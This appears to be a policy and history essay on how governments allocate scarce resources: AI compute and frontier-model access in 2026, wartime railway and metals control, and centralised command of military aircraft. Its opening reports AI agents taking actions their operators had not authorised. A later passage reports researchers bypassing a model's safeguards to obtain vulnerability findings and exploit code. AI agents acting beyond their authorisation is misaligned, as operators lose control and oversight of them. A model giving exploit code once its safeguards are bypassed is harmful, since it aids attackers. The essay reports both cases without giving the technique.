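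Agents can't quit, but they don't always obey. In the 2026 incidents, agents took actions their operators hadn't authorised, and none was a principled objection to an order. An operator that replaces staff with agents therefore loses some useful disobedience and may get a more dangerous kind. The reviewers are then the people best placed to object, but in the invented company each reviewer covers 30 agents and has 12 minutes a day to judge each agent's work.

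## Compute and model access allocated by governments

Companies own most of the world's AI compute. A government that wants to influence who uses AI compute can buy its own chips, but in 2026 the US government got faster results by telling two companies who could use their models.

### Public computers for researchers

Several governments pay for compute and give it to researchers and small companies. Their programmes differ most in who owns the machines (chip counts are from 2025):

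| Programme | Main machines | Owners | Who decides the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource | University and federal supercomputers, plus cloud credits that companies donate | Universities, federal laboratories and companies | The National Science Foundation and partner agencies |
| UK AI Research Resource | Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, and the smaller Dawn in Cambridge | Universities, using public money | The science ministry and the public research funder |
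| EuroHPC | Supercomputers in several countries. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 GH200s | A joint EU body and the host countries | The EU body for its part of the machine time, the host country for the rest |
| IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000 chips of several makes | Private companies | The government, which approves users and pays up to 40% of the price |

All four rely mostly on committee quotas, with officials or outside experts judging whether a project is worthwhile and would run well on the machine. A government can therefore decide each project's share even where it owns none of the hardware, as in India. It also has some power to direct the work, since a call for applications can name the subject. In 2025 India granted 4,096 H100s for six months to Sarvam, a start-up it had picked to build a model for Indian languages, which was equivalent to about 11% of the mission's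 chips.

These programmes are small next to private clusters. SpaceX has been renting Anthropic about 50,000 H200s, which is twice as many chips as JUPITER has and nine times as many as Isambard-AI. Both public machines use GH200s, which are of the same generation. Many research groups share each public machine, while Anthropic is a single tenant. A public committee can decide which academics can run large experiments, but it has little influence over who builds the most advanced models.

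In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) counts the American and European programmes among resources that their users might govern together, as some villages govern a fishery. One condition he takes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom is that most people affected by the rules can help change them. Even a programme that serves many people doesn't meet that condition if an agency sets the rules and researchers can only apply for access.

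China's government is trying to join up compute that telecom companies, local authorities and private firms already own. Under a 2022 plan called "Eastern Data, Western Computing", it set up eight regional hubs and steered new data centres towards inland provinces with cheap land and power. In the longer term, it aims to build a national network where a customer anywhere can rent spare compute from any centre. Beijing mainly directs where companies build, and has less control over who gets the chips. By 2025 many of the new centres stood largely idle. A network could find customers for some of them, because pooled chips stay busier than chips held in separate stocks. But small centres with different makes of chip, hundreds of kilometres apart, can't easily work together on one large training run.

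### The Pentagon's $29.5 billion

The US Defense Department wants to own much more AI infrastructure. Edwards (2026) reports in *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* that it asked for $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal" in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. The plan covers highly secure data centres, AI supercomputers, GPUs, and a fund for energy, manufacturing, communications and logistics. An official called it an investment in "government-owned AI infrastructure" that would make the most of federal buying power.

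If the Pentagon spent half the money on eight-chip B300 servers at $1 million each, roughly the American price in late 2026, it would get 118,000 chips. It would own those chips and could divide them among the armed services, choose the work they do and refuse users. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in a speech to industry that the department would build data centres on military land and draw on private capital, according to the War Department (the administration's name for the Defense Department). If a company owned the chips on a military base, the Pentagon would have less control over them, and its powers would depend on the contract.

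Congress hasn't yet passed the defence spending bill that would settle the request. The administration split its $1.5 trillion defence budget into $1.15 trillion of ordinary annual spending and $350 billion that it hoped to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that needs no Democratic votes in the Senate. MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027* reports that the House policy bill left out the $350 billion and that members of both parties had doubts about paying for major technology programmes this way. Any AI money in the $350 billion is therefore the least secure. Senate Republicans moved some of the administration's one-time requests, worth nearly $69 billion, into their annual bill, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*.

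In the meantime, a stopgap law funds the government until 11 December. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the law, *Division A*, says the Pentagon may not use the money to start new programmes or sign multiyear contracts unless the law makes an exception. That probably rules out most of the AI Arsenal for now. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that the White House budget office is preparing for another stopgap that would last until 31 March. By then the Democrats, who won both chambers in November, will be writing the final bill.

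### Priority under the Defense Production Act

The US government can get priority access to chips it doesn't own. Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept a defence contract and fill it before its other orders. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities.

The first power works through priority ratings. An agency marks a contract "DO" or, for the most urgent programmes, "DX". The supplier fills DX orders first, then DO orders, then everyone else's, and passes the rating on to its own suppliers. Suppose a cloud company has ordered all 100 servers that a server maker can finish this month. If the Pentagon places a rated order for 30, the cloud company gets 70. A rating has no built-in ceiling, so the Pentagon could also order all 100 and leave the cloud company with none.

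With the allocation power, the government could instead set a quota by telling the maker to reserve 30 servers every month, or by limiting how many any customer receives. The law makes quotas harder to impose. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the military can't otherwise get what it needs without seriously disrupting that market.

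Chips and servers are clearly materials. Rented compute is less certain, but the Act also covers services and facilities, so the government could argue that cloud computing qualifies. In 2023 President Biden used a different part of the Act to make developers report large training runs, in an order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. To monopolise compute for frontier training, as Hastings-Woodhouse suggests it could, the government would need to use the allocation power and make the finding that power requires. That finding would have been easier to defend in the spring of 2026, when many providers didn't have even 64 chips available to rent, than in December.

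The Act's original version let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Title I can give the Pentagon priority over other buyers of a company's servers, but the Pentagon still has to buy them.

The definition of defence has also widened. Grabow (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have turned a law for wartime mobilisation into a general tool for steering the economy. The Congressional Research Service (2026) supports this with a list of uses that includes the COVID-19 pandemic, clean energy and domestic minerals. A president who wanted to call AI chips a defence need would have plenty of precedents, though most are for boosting supply, which is much less intrusive than rationing civilian buyers.

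The Act was in force at the start of December 2026. It had lapsed in October 2025, but Congress revived it that November and later extended it to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). The stopgap law that Trump signed on 3 September extended it again (The Trucker, *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump*, 2026). The neighbouring extensions in the Senate Appropriations Committee's text (2026) run to 11 December, so this one probably does too.

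Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA* reports that the House has voted to renew the Act through 2031 as part of its defence policy bill. The Senate hasn't taken the bill up. One amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) would limit a president's control over the civilian distribution of any material to one year, with one extension of up to 180 days. That limit would matter a great deal for chip allocation, because many of the contracts cloud companies now demand are longer than a year.

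If the Defense Production Act lapsed, the government wouldn't lose all of its priority at once. The law firm Haynes Boone explains that agencies couldn't sign new rated contracts or add ratings to old ones, but could arguably keep placing rated orders under contracts they had already signed. The section on voluntary agreements among companies has no expiry date. Trump invoked it in June to tackle munitions shortages, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

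### The dispute over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

That summer the administration intervened in AI without using the Act. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directing agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", meaning those whose hacking abilities pass a threshold set by a classified test. Under the framework, developers could give the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and work with it to choose those partners. The order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing or permits. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called it voluntary in form, but noted that it created substantial machinery for reviewing models before release.

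Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used compulsion. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer, for selected partners in its cybersecurity programme, Project Glasswing. The Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, and barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The research firm Gartner said no government had previously blocked a model that customers were already using, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

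The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic says every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. If so, keeping Fable 5 offline did little to stop attackers. This claim comes from the company under restriction, but it is specific enough for others to check. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also refuses harmless requests more often.

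On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations. The same day OpenAI said it would limit its new models to a small group of trusted partners at the White House's request (The National, *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire*, 2026). The free-speech group FIRE objected that nobody outside the administration knew what factors it was using. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that limiting access risked undercutting the pro-innovation strategy Trump had set out a year earlier (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence.

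In July CNBC reported that the administration had gone further and was dictating which companies could use new frontier models. The report, which ChinaTechNews reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cites two people familiar with the matter, one of whom said companies would need explicit approval for each partner. CNBC also reported that Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, would put the White House in charge of those approvals. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases and said "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

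The denial fits the text of the June order, which gives the clearinghouse no role in choosing users, but it doesn't fit what happened to Anthropic. When Fable 5 returned, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" it, in a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). So the government approved one release in June. The claim that it would approve every partner from July onwards is much less certain, because it rests on anonymous sources, and outlets such as Quartz (2026) that repeated it were relying on CNBC.

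The published rules can't settle the question because the administration finished its testing framework in August but still hadn't released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A company that knows what happened to Fable 5 may also treat a request as an order. Both accounts could then be partly right, since developers would hold back a model whenever officials asked, even though no official signs an approval.

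### Allocation without ownership

A frontier model usually runs on chips its developer owns or rents, and customers use it over the internet. Someone barred from the model can't gain access with money or with compute of their own. Whoever controls the list of users therefore allocates access to the model's capabilities, even if they own neither the model nor the chips.

The government's power to reject partners is formally a veto, but it also affects how much compute the remaining partners get. Suppose a developer has enough compute to run 10,000 agents on a new model and divides them equally among ten partners. If the government rejects four, the other six can have about 1,667 agents each instead of 1,000, even though officials haven't set any quotas. The more candidates the developer has to submit for each place, the closer the veto comes to choosing the partners. Early access works like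 a priority rating, since the government gets up to 30 days with a model before the other partners do.

Governments can also control access quickly and cheaply. The June directive took effect the same day and needed no money from Congress, while the $29.5 billion request was still pending in December. Control of access can also lead to a share of the compute. When the controls ended, Anthropic announced commitments that included a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Anthropic says this builds on earlier cooperation, so the dispute may not have caused it, but a government that can switch off a company's product has strong leverage when it asks for compute.

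However, the method is crude: the government wanted to exclude foreigners but excluded Americans too, because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart. It also works only while the alternatives are worse. In July, according to CNBC, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the administration was blocking allied countries from the most powerful American models. Those allies can use Chinese models instead, and when the weights are public, they can run them on their own chips without US officials approving the users.

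## Wartime control of railways and metals

In 2026 the US government decided who could use some AI models but left the chips and data centres with the companies. It took far more control during the two world wars, when it ran the railways and rationed steel, copper and aluminium. In both wars, officials first tried to manage by only setting priorities.

### The congestion of 1917

When the First World War began, private companies ran the American railways. William McAdoo, who later took charge of them, counted 2,905 companies and 397,000 miles of track in his *Report to the President* (1918). Many of the companies had put off buying cars and enlarging terminals. In *Transportation* (1929), Cunningham blames the delays on rising wages and material costs, and on federal regulators who were reluctant to let the companies charge more.

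Allied orders for war supplies then filled the railways' remaining capacity. Freight traffic grew 32% in 1916, and by the end of the year the railways were short of more than 114,000 freight cars, according to Financial History (2024). Crowded ports made the shortage worse, because a loaded car that can't unload is unavailable to other shippers and holds up the trains behind it.

After the United States entered the war in April 1917, the railway companies agreed to stop competing and run their lines together under a Railroads' War Board. This worked at first, but the board had no money for new equipment and no authority to decide which freight had priority. Cunningham adds that the companies couldn't be sure antitrust law allowed them to cooperate, and that their employees were threatening to strike. By the end of the year, coal for ships and winter heating was stuck hundreds of miles from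 the coast, as EBSCO's *The Railway Control Act* describes.

### One railway system

President Woodrow Wilson took over the railways in the last week of December 1917, under a wartime power that Congress had granted the year before. He put McAdoo, his Treasury secretary, in charge of a new agency, the United States Railroad Administration. The government rented the lines, promising to pay each company its average net operating income for the three years to June 1917 and to keep its property in good repair. The owners kept their title, but the government decided what the trains carried, which routes they took, and who had to wait.

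McAdoo divided the country into seven regions and put an experienced railway executive in charge of each. He gave these directors wide discretion and kept his Washington staff small. The directors had to give up their posts in the railway companies so that they would not favour their former employers' lines.

Separate companies had often sent freight by longer routes to keep it on their own tracks. The administration shortened routes and spread the traffic. Fast trains between Chicago and the East took the northern lines where possible, freeing the crowded lines around Pittsburgh for freight that started there. The administration also merged terminals, cut passenger trains, ordered standard locomotives and cars, and required permits for less essential freight.

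The Railroad Administration also pooled freight cars. Previously, a railway paid a daily rent for each car that belonged to another company, so it had a reason to send the car home even if it was empty. McAdoo abolished those rents, and the administration could then send any car to the nearest shipper who needed one.

Cunningham found that the congestion eased within a few months and that the railways carried more in 1918 than in any earlier year. According to Financial History, the administration reallocated 850,000 cars, and a shortage of 148,000 cars in November 1917 became a small surplus by November 1918. But some of the relief would have come anyway, because the takeover began in an unusually harsh winter and the fighting ended in November 1918.

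It is also hard to separate the effects of central allocation from those of the other measures that came with it. The administration spent about $1.2 billion on track, locomotives and cars, raised wages, and had the antitrust laws suspended. The War Board had tried to unify the railways without any of these advantages. Its failure shows that voluntary pooling wasn't enough in 1917, but it doesn't show that pooling needed a government operator. Private managers with the same money and legal protection might have done much better.

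The government lost about $1.1 billion over the 26 months it ran the railways. It had to pay the companies their rent whatever the trains earned. McAdoo backdated a wage increase to January 1918 but raised fares and freight rates only from June, and the administration left rates unchanged in 1919 while costs kept rising. Part of the loss was in effect a subsidy to shippers, because within six months of the railways' return to private control, regulators let the companies raise freight rates by 25 to 40%, depending on the region. The loss is therefore poor evidence that the government ran the trains inefficiently.

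### Returning the railways

The Federal Control Act of March 1918 let federal control of the railways last up to 21 months after the president proclaimed the ratification of a peace treaty, and he could end it earlier. One weakness of this sunset clause was that it depended on an event that might never happen. The Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles in November 1919, so the 21 months hadn't begun when the government returned the railways to their owners.

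In December 1918, McAdoo asked Congress for a fixed five-year extension, to January 1924. He argued that 21 months was too short to plan improvements or to test a unified system in peacetime, and that staff would work badly if they expected the management to change. His argument has some merit, since few people will invest in a system that may soon be broken up. But five more years would also have given the administration time to become hard to remove. Congress didn't grant the extension. McAdoo resigned, and his deputy, Walker Hines, succeeded him on 11 January 1919, as Burns recounts in *United States Railroad Administration (USRA)*.

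The railway unions wanted public ownership instead. Their lawyer, Glenn Plumb, proposed that the government buy the lines with bonds and lease them to a public corporation, but Congress never passed the Plumb Plan. The president would have appointed a third of the corporation's directors, the managers would have chosen another third, and the other employees would have chosen the rest, so people who worked on the railways would have held most of the seats. The government and the employees would have shared any surplus. Shippers and passengers would have had to rely on the president's appointees and the regulators who set rates to protect their interests.

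Congress chose private operation with stronger regulation. The *Transportation Act of 1920* passed the House by 250 votes to 150 and the Senate by 47 to 17, and the companies got their lines back on 1 March. The act told the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal regulator, to set rates that would give the railways a fair return. The railways now needed the commission's permission to build or abandon a line. The government kept a version of its wartime powers for emergencies, when the commission could redirect cars, make companies share terminals and give some freight priority. The government also kept the boats and barges it had acquired for inland waterways.

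Car shortages came back in 1920, when traffic was heavy, and caused serious delays. But Cunningham's later figures suggest that ending the pool wasn't a mistake. The companies spent almost $6 billion on improvements from 1920 to 1927. By 1927 they were carrying substantially more freight than in 1920, without undue delay and with slightly fewer cars, because the cars were larger and the companies used them better. Unified control helped in an emergency, but the railways didn't need it once they could pay for better equipment.

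### Priority inflation

When the United States began to rearm in 1940, officials relied on priority ratings to put military contracts first. *The Paradox of Planning*, by the economists Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), describes how this system broke down. The ratings ran from A to C, with ten grades under each letter and A-1 at the top. Officials could expect blame if a contract they rated below A-1 was late, but not for the delays an A-1 rating caused elsewhere. Contractors could also rate their orders to subcontractors, and they tended to choose A-1 too.

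Suppose a mill can ship 100 tons of steel this month and has A-1 orders for 150. The mill can't tell from the rating which 50 tons to leave out, and A-2 orders get nothing. In November 1941 officials split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and they later added higher ranks, up to AAA. The scale became stable only when raw materials were plentiful most of the time.

During the summer and autumn of 1942, scores, perhaps hundreds, of production lines closed briefly because materials had stopped arriving, according to the Budget Bureau's official history, *Full Tide of War*. Meanwhile, some shipyards held steel they couldn't use for 18 months, although the navy urgently needed escort ships to fight submarines.

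### The feasibility dispute of 1942

A better ranking wouldn't have been enough, because the military was ordering more than the country could make. In January 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt had created the War Production Board to direct the war economy and chosen Donald Nelson, a Sears executive, to run it. Nelson let the army and navy keep placing their own contracts. Each service pressed for its own weapons, and nobody had to keep their combined orders within what the country could produce.

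The economists Robert Nathan, chairman of the War Production Board's Planning Committee, and Simon Kuznets, who led its research, estimated the most that the country could produce for the war. They started with the economy's total output and the size of the labour force, estimated how far both could grow, and subtracted what civilians would need. Edelstein's *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001) treats the dispute that followed as a key point in deciding how large the forces would be.

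The services' programmes for 1942 came to about $60 billion, but the economists thought the most industry could produce was about $40 billion. American industry beat that estimate by 10%, or about $4 billion, which still left it about $16 billion short of the services' programmes. In October, Nathan reported that the programmes for 1943 added up to $115 billion and were impossible.

High targets can do harm even if everyone produces as much as they can. Factories were finishing the easy items ahead of schedule and falling behind on the hard ones. If a plant makes 100 tank bodies but only 60 engines arrive, the army gets 60 tanks, and the steel in the other 40 bodies is useless until more engines come. Nathan's committee wanted a single authority to decide on a programme that fitted both the military strategy and the economy.

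Hoover Institution's *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, a review of a book on the dispute, names the leading opponents as General Brehon Somervell, the army's head of supply; Admiral Robinson, who ran the navy's procurement; and Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson. Somervell recommended hiding the economists' analysis from "thoughtful men", which gave Lacey his title. He also wanted the military to control production itself, and in May he had proposed a plan for this, according to HistoryNet. Roosevelt and Congress never agreed to military control.

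The services accepted lower totals. The army's supply programme for 1942 started at $62 billion in February, fell to $38 billion in May, rose to $40 billion in September and ended at $31 billion in November. The November figure was close to what industry delivered, but it was bound to be with only seven weeks of the year left. A better test is 1943, when munitions, war construction and new war factories came to about $80 billion at that year's costs, far below $115 billion. This doesn't prove that industry couldn't have reached $115 billion, since the services had cut their orders by then, but it would have had to produce 44% more than it did.

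### The Controlled Materials Plan, step by step

The Board still needed a way to keep orders within the supply of metal. Under its first attempt, the Production Requirements Plan, about 10,000 large contractors reported their needs directly to Washington, which then decided how much of each material every plant could buy. The Board didn't have enough staff to do this well, and the army and some large manufacturers opposed it.

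In September 1942 Nelson brought in Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had been working for the military's procurement board. Eberstadt combined a British system for steel with proposals from the services and from car industry engineers to form the Controlled Materials Plan, which he announced on 2 November. It covered only carbon and alloy steel, copper and aluminium, on the theory that anyone who controlled these metals could steer most other war production. The War Production Board's official instructions, *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942), named seven "claimant agencies", among them the War Department, the Navy and the Maritime Commission, which built merchant ships. By August 1943 there were fourteen, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943).

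The plan worked like this:

1. Each main contractor listed the metal that went into one unit of its product, including scrap, and how long before delivery it needed the metal. The claimant agency used these lists to work out its total needs.
2. The Board estimated how much metal the mills could supply in the coming quarter.
3. A Requirements Committee, on which every claimant agency had a seat, compared the requests with the supply. Its chairman, a senior Board official, then set each agency's quota of each metal.
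4. The agency cut its programmes to fit the quota and divided the metal among its main contractors.
5. The contractors passed part of their allotments to subcontractors, who could pass part of theirs further down. An allotment number went with each order and served as a ration ticket.
6. The mills filled orders that carried a valid number and reported their shipments to the Board. Cheating could mean a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both.

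Makers of common goods such as bolts and electric motors, which went into many different weapons, got their metal directly from the Board.

In the last quarter of 1943, the agencies asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, 27% more than the 15.4 million the Board expected to have. The Board allotted 16.7 million, about 85% of what the agencies wanted, and they passed 15.9 million on to their main contractors. The Board allotted more than it expected to have because it knew some allotments would go unused, for example if a contractor was short of workers or the army canceled a weapon.

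Officials could issue any number of A-1 ratings, but an agency that gave 1,000 tons to one contractor had 1,000 tons less for the others, so it now had a reason to refuse weak requests itself. The agencies still exaggerated their needs to the Board, whose own staff checked the claims.

The plan was also less centralised than the one it replaced. Landon-Lane and Rockoff call it a retreat from detailed planning, because the Board no longer chose what most plants received. The Board set the totals and left the rest to people who knew the contracts, which partly answered Hayek's objection that planners lack local knowledge. But this also gave much of the allocation to the military, which had wanted control of the economy from the start.

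A shipyard might have all the steel it needed but no valves or motors, just as an AI company might have plenty of chips but too few people to review its agents' work. The Board therefore also controlled the delivery schedules of critical parts, under Charles Wilson, the president of General Electric. Wilson and Eberstadt fought for control of the same divisions of the Board, and Nelson settled the dispute by forcing Eberstadt out in February 1943. The plan began partial operation that April and became compulsory in July.

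### Whether the plan raised output

For decades most historians gave the plan great credit. The journalist Eliot Janeway wrote in 1951 that it "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower". He relied on annual figures, which look impressive. By the Board's own index, munitions output rose from $31.6 billion in 1942 to $56.4 billion in 1943 at constant prices.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff looked at monthly figures instead. When the plan became compulsory in July 1943, munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak. Kuznets estimated that war output rose by only 2.3% between the second and fourth quarters of that year. Landon-Lane and Rockoff also tested for sudden changes in the growth of seven kinds of munitions. Growth in most of them sped up in January 1942, just after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and slowed in late 1943 or 1944. Between those dates, growth sped up again only for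 ammunition, in February 1943, two months before the plan began.

Metal was no longer very scarce by then, either. Copper output peaked in June 1943 and aluminium output in October, and both then fell because orders fell, not because the mills had reached their limit. Contractors left allotments unused, which they would hardly have done if metal had been hard to get. At first, the plan did not even constrain the aircraft programme. The office that allocated the programme's aluminium overstated its needs for two quarters and didn't cut production when it received less than it had asked for.

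The plan may still have helped factories use metal and workers better. In the Maritime Commission's shipyards, output per hour of work rose by about 12% between July 1943 and its peak later that year. Landon-Lane and Rockoff treat this rise as the most the plan could have added there, and think most of it came from building the same ship many times. In their statistical model, the plan's estimated effect on munitions growth is usually positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

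They suggest that the boom resembled a gold rush. The government offered good prices and paid for factories, so companies and workers moved quickly into war production, and output rose once the factories were ready. The aluminium company Alcoa tripled production between 1941 and 1943, after the government offered it contracts with substantial profits and little risk. But the comparison understates the government's role, since the government was the main buyer and decided what to order.

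The working paper had not been peer reviewed, though Rockoff, one of its authors, had accepted the traditional story in earlier work before changing his mind. Its monthly figures are convincing evidence against Janeway, because a plan that started in the spring of 1943 can't explain earlier growth. They are weaker evidence on whether production would have stayed so high without the plan. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think it would have, since the factories and trained workers were already in place. The figures also aren't evidence against the effect of the cuts that followed the feasibility dispute, which came months before the plan and may have mattered more.

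### The dispute over civilian production in 1944

As war orders fell, some factories had idle machines and workers. In January 1944 Nelson said that large-scale civilian production would have to wait until the course of the war was clearer, according to the trade magazine Steel (1944). In June he proposed preparing for it by letting manufacturers build trial models of peacetime products and order the tools to make them, and by easing restrictions on aluminium. He also proposed "spot authorization", under which the Board's local offices could let a plant make civilian goods if it had workers and materials not needed for the war.

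The War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* argues that it was better to keep workers in place in case war orders returned, because some of them, especially women, left the labour force altogether when a plant closed.

The military objected strongly. Its leaders feared that workers would leave munitions plants for safer peacetime jobs, and that the public would think the war was nearly won. Many large contractors also wanted to wait. They were still busy with war orders, and smaller companies that had lost their contracts could have started selling refrigerators before them. Wilson and other executives on loan to the Board sided with the military against Nelson. The contractors' motives are hard to judge, because they would have asked for delay whether they were concerned for the war effort or protecting their markets.

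James Byrnes, who coordinated the home front for Roosevelt, let the programme go ahead in stages and delayed spot authorization until mid-August. That month Roosevelt sent Nelson on a mission to China, which in effect removed him from the Board. Julius Krug, a former Board official, replaced him.

In September the services returned more than 300,000 tons of steel they had expected to need that autumn. The Board set up a reserve of steel for civilian production, but plants received permission to use very little of it. Then heavy fighting in Europe raised the demand for ammunition, and on 7 December the Board ordered that civilian production, with few exceptions, should not rise above its current level.

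The military turned out to be partly right, since it did need more weapons, but its own planners had misjudged those needs when they gave back the steel. The quantities at stake were also small. In all of 1944, the office responsible for civilian needs received less than 1.5% of the carbon steel allotted. By spring the Board had found that shortages of workers and certain parts limited war production more than shortages of metal did, so the stronger objection to Nelson's programme was that it might draw away workers. Spot authorization was meant to prevent that by using only people the war didn't need, although local officials could misjudge who those people were.

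The Board had been careful to loosen its controls in ways it could reverse. When it relaxed the rules on aluminium in July, it rejected suggestions to remove the metal from the plan altogether, so it could tighten the rules again in December without building a new system.

### Closure in 1945 and revival in the Korean War

The Controlled Materials Plan ran for ten quarters and ended on 30 September 1945, four weeks after Japan's formal surrender. The Board closed in November, and a smaller agency took over its remaining controls.

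Many people in government and industry still knew how the plan worked, and the government brought it back during the Korean War. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, and a new National Production Authority began rationing steel, copper and aluminium under the old plan's name in July 1951. The rules soon became detailed again. Plating's *Washington Orders* (1952), written for the electroplating trade, reported that in January 1952 the authority made it harder for small users to authorise their own copper purchases and required makers of common goods to get permission before using copper they had in stock on top of their quarterly quota. The second plan ended in mid-1953, but the government kept a smaller system for reserving metal for military orders.

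## Military aircraft and drones under one commander

An air force can send the same aircraft to help one unit in the morning and another in the afternoon, whereas a shipyard can use a ton of steel only once. Armed forces have argued since the First World War about who should decide where aircraft go. A single commander can concentrate them all where the fighting is worst, but when each division or fleet has its own, help arrives sooner and comes from crews who have trained with the people they support.

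### Concentration against speed

Suppose two army divisions each have enough aircraft for 48 sorties a day (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft). One division is under heavy attack and could use 90 sorties, while the other needs only 20. If each division controls its own aircraft, they fly 48 + 20 = 68 useful sorties. One commander in charge of both groups could use all 96.

But requests to a distant headquarters take time, and by then some targets will have moved. Suppose 80% of a division's own sorties arrive in time to help, but only 60% of the central commander's do. (These numbers are invented.) The timely sorties are then

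separate: 68 × 0.8 ≈ 54

central: 96 × 0.6 ≈ 58

The central commander does slightly better on the day when the divisions' needs are uneven. On a day when each division needs 45 sorties, he does much worse, delivering 54 timely sorties against 72 when the divisions control their own aircraft, because neither division is short of aircraft and sharing them gains nothing. Central control of aircraft, like a shared pool of chips, therefore works best when users' needs peak at different times. The results also depend on how fast headquarters handles requests. If 75% of the commander's sorties arrived in time, he would be about 18 timely sorties ahead on the uneven day and fewer than 5 behind on the even one.

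### Britain's naval aircraft, 1918 to 1939

On 1 April 1918 Britain merged the army and navy air services into the Royal Air Force (RAF). The two services had been competing for the same engines and factories, and neither had stopped German bombers from raiding London. The navy gave up about 55,000 people and nearly 3,000 aircraft.

The Admiralty, which ran the navy, and the Air Ministry then shared control of the aircraft that flew from ships, known from 1924 as the Fleet Air Arm. The Admiralty decided how many it needed, paid for them and commanded them at sea. The Air Ministry bought them, trained the pilots and administered the squadrons ashore. A 1924 compromise let naval officers fill up to 70% of the pilots' posts, but they had to hold an RAF rank as well.

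The navy complained for years that an air force built around bombers neglected naval aircraft. By 1939 the main strike aircraft on British carriers was the Swordfish, an open-cockpit biplane with a top speed of about 140 miles per hour, while the American and Japanese navies had faster monoplanes. Divided control probably contributed to this gap, but the navy itself had asked for versatile aircraft at the expense of speed, and many admirals trusted anti-aircraft guns more than fighters to protect their ships. The Swordfish was also effective despite its age. In November 1940 a small force of them put three Italian battleships out of action at Taranto.

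Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister who coordinated defence, settled the dispute in July 1937 by dividing the aircraft according to where they were based. The navy got full control of those that flew from ships. The RAF kept the flying boats and other shore-based aircraft that patrolled the sea, which the navy had also wanted. Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, announced the decision on 30 July, but the navy didn't take over until 24 May 1939 because it first needed its own airfields, mechanics and schools. Even after that, the RAF lent it mechanics and kept giving its pilots their basic training.

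The Air Ministry continued to buy the navy's aircraft until 1940, when a separate Ministry of Aircraft Production took over. Inskip's decision therefore ended the RAF's control over ship-based squadrons but left purchasing centralized.

The shore-based aircraft belonged to the RAF's Coastal Command. In 1941 the Admiralty took operational control of them, but being able to direct the aircraft was of limited use to the navy while someone else decided how many there were. Coastal Command had to compete with the RAF's bombers for new aircraft. At the start of 1943 it had only one squadron of the very-long-range Liberators that could protect convoys in the middle of the Atlantic, where German submarines were sinking many ships.

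### North Africa and the manual of 1943

American troops landed in Morocco and Algeria in November 1942 with a new Army manual, FM 31-35, that gave ground commanders the final say over which targets their supporting aircraft attacked first. Some commanders came to treat the aircraft as their own. In January 1943 an American corps in Tunisia turned down a French request for air reconnaissance because the corps was not responsible for the area.

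Ground commanders also asked for "umbrellas", fighters that circled over their troops all day. This reassured the troops but used aircraft badly. If a squadron keeps four fighters overhead from dawn to dusk, twenty attacking aircraft that arrive together will outnumber them five to one, even if the squadron has many more fighters on the ground.

At the Casablanca conference in January 1943, the Allies agreed to unify their air forces in the Mediterranean. In mid-February, just before the Germans beat the Americans at Kasserine Pass, Air Marshal Arthur Coningham of the RAF took charge of the aircraft supporting the armies in Tunisia. He stopped most of the standing patrols over ground troops and sent his aircraft to attack enemy airfields, so that fewer German aircraft would reach the troops.

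Troops could still see German bombers above them but not the raids on distant airfields. On 1 April General George Patton reported that his forward troops had been bombed all morning without air cover. Coningham replied, in a message to many headquarters, that Patton's corps might be using the air force as an alibi and might not be fit for battle. Coningham's superior made him apologise.

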